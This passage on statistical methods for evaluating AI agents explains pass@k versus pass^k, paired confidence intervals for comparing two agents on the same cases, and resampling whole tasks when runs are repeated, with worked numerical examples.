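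Evaluations should run each task several times, because an agent's results vary between attempts and an average success rate doesn't show how reliable it is on a given task. Anthropic distinguishes pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, from pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt has an independent 75% chance of success, pass@3 is 98% and pass^3 is 42%. On the retail tasks in τ-bench, GPT-5 succeeded at least once in four attempts on 92% of tasks, but in all four on only 58%. A report on an agent that issues refunds should include pass^k, calculated once for all successes and again for only those supported by evidence.

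**Use paired intervals.** When two agents face the same cases, the evaluator should compare them case by case, as Lin and colleagues did when they removed a decisive record from cases that the agents had also attempted with the record in place. Suppose that both agents reached a supported success in 46 of the 100 cases, only B did in 20, only A did in six, and neither did in 28. B's lead is (20 − 6) / 100, or 14 points. The standard error of a paired difference is

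√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

where b and c are the numbers of cases that only one agent passed, and n is the number of cases. Here it is 4.9 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 4 to 24 points. Treating the two sets of runs as unrelated would give a wider interval, from about 0.5 to 27.5. For accuracy, suppose that only A was right in 16 cases and only B in 10. A's lead is six points, with an interval from −4 to 16, so it could easily be due to chance.

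Five attempts at one task provide less information than single attempts at five tasks, so confidence intervals need to account for repeated runs. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), which tests automatic policy checks on airline agents, has 250 runs per condition but only 50 tasks. It therefore calculates its intervals by resampling whole tasks with replacement 20,000 times, keeping each task's results from both conditions together. Evaluators can use the same method for accuracy, supported success or any gated score. They should also publish the results for each task so that others can repeat the calculation with a different gate.
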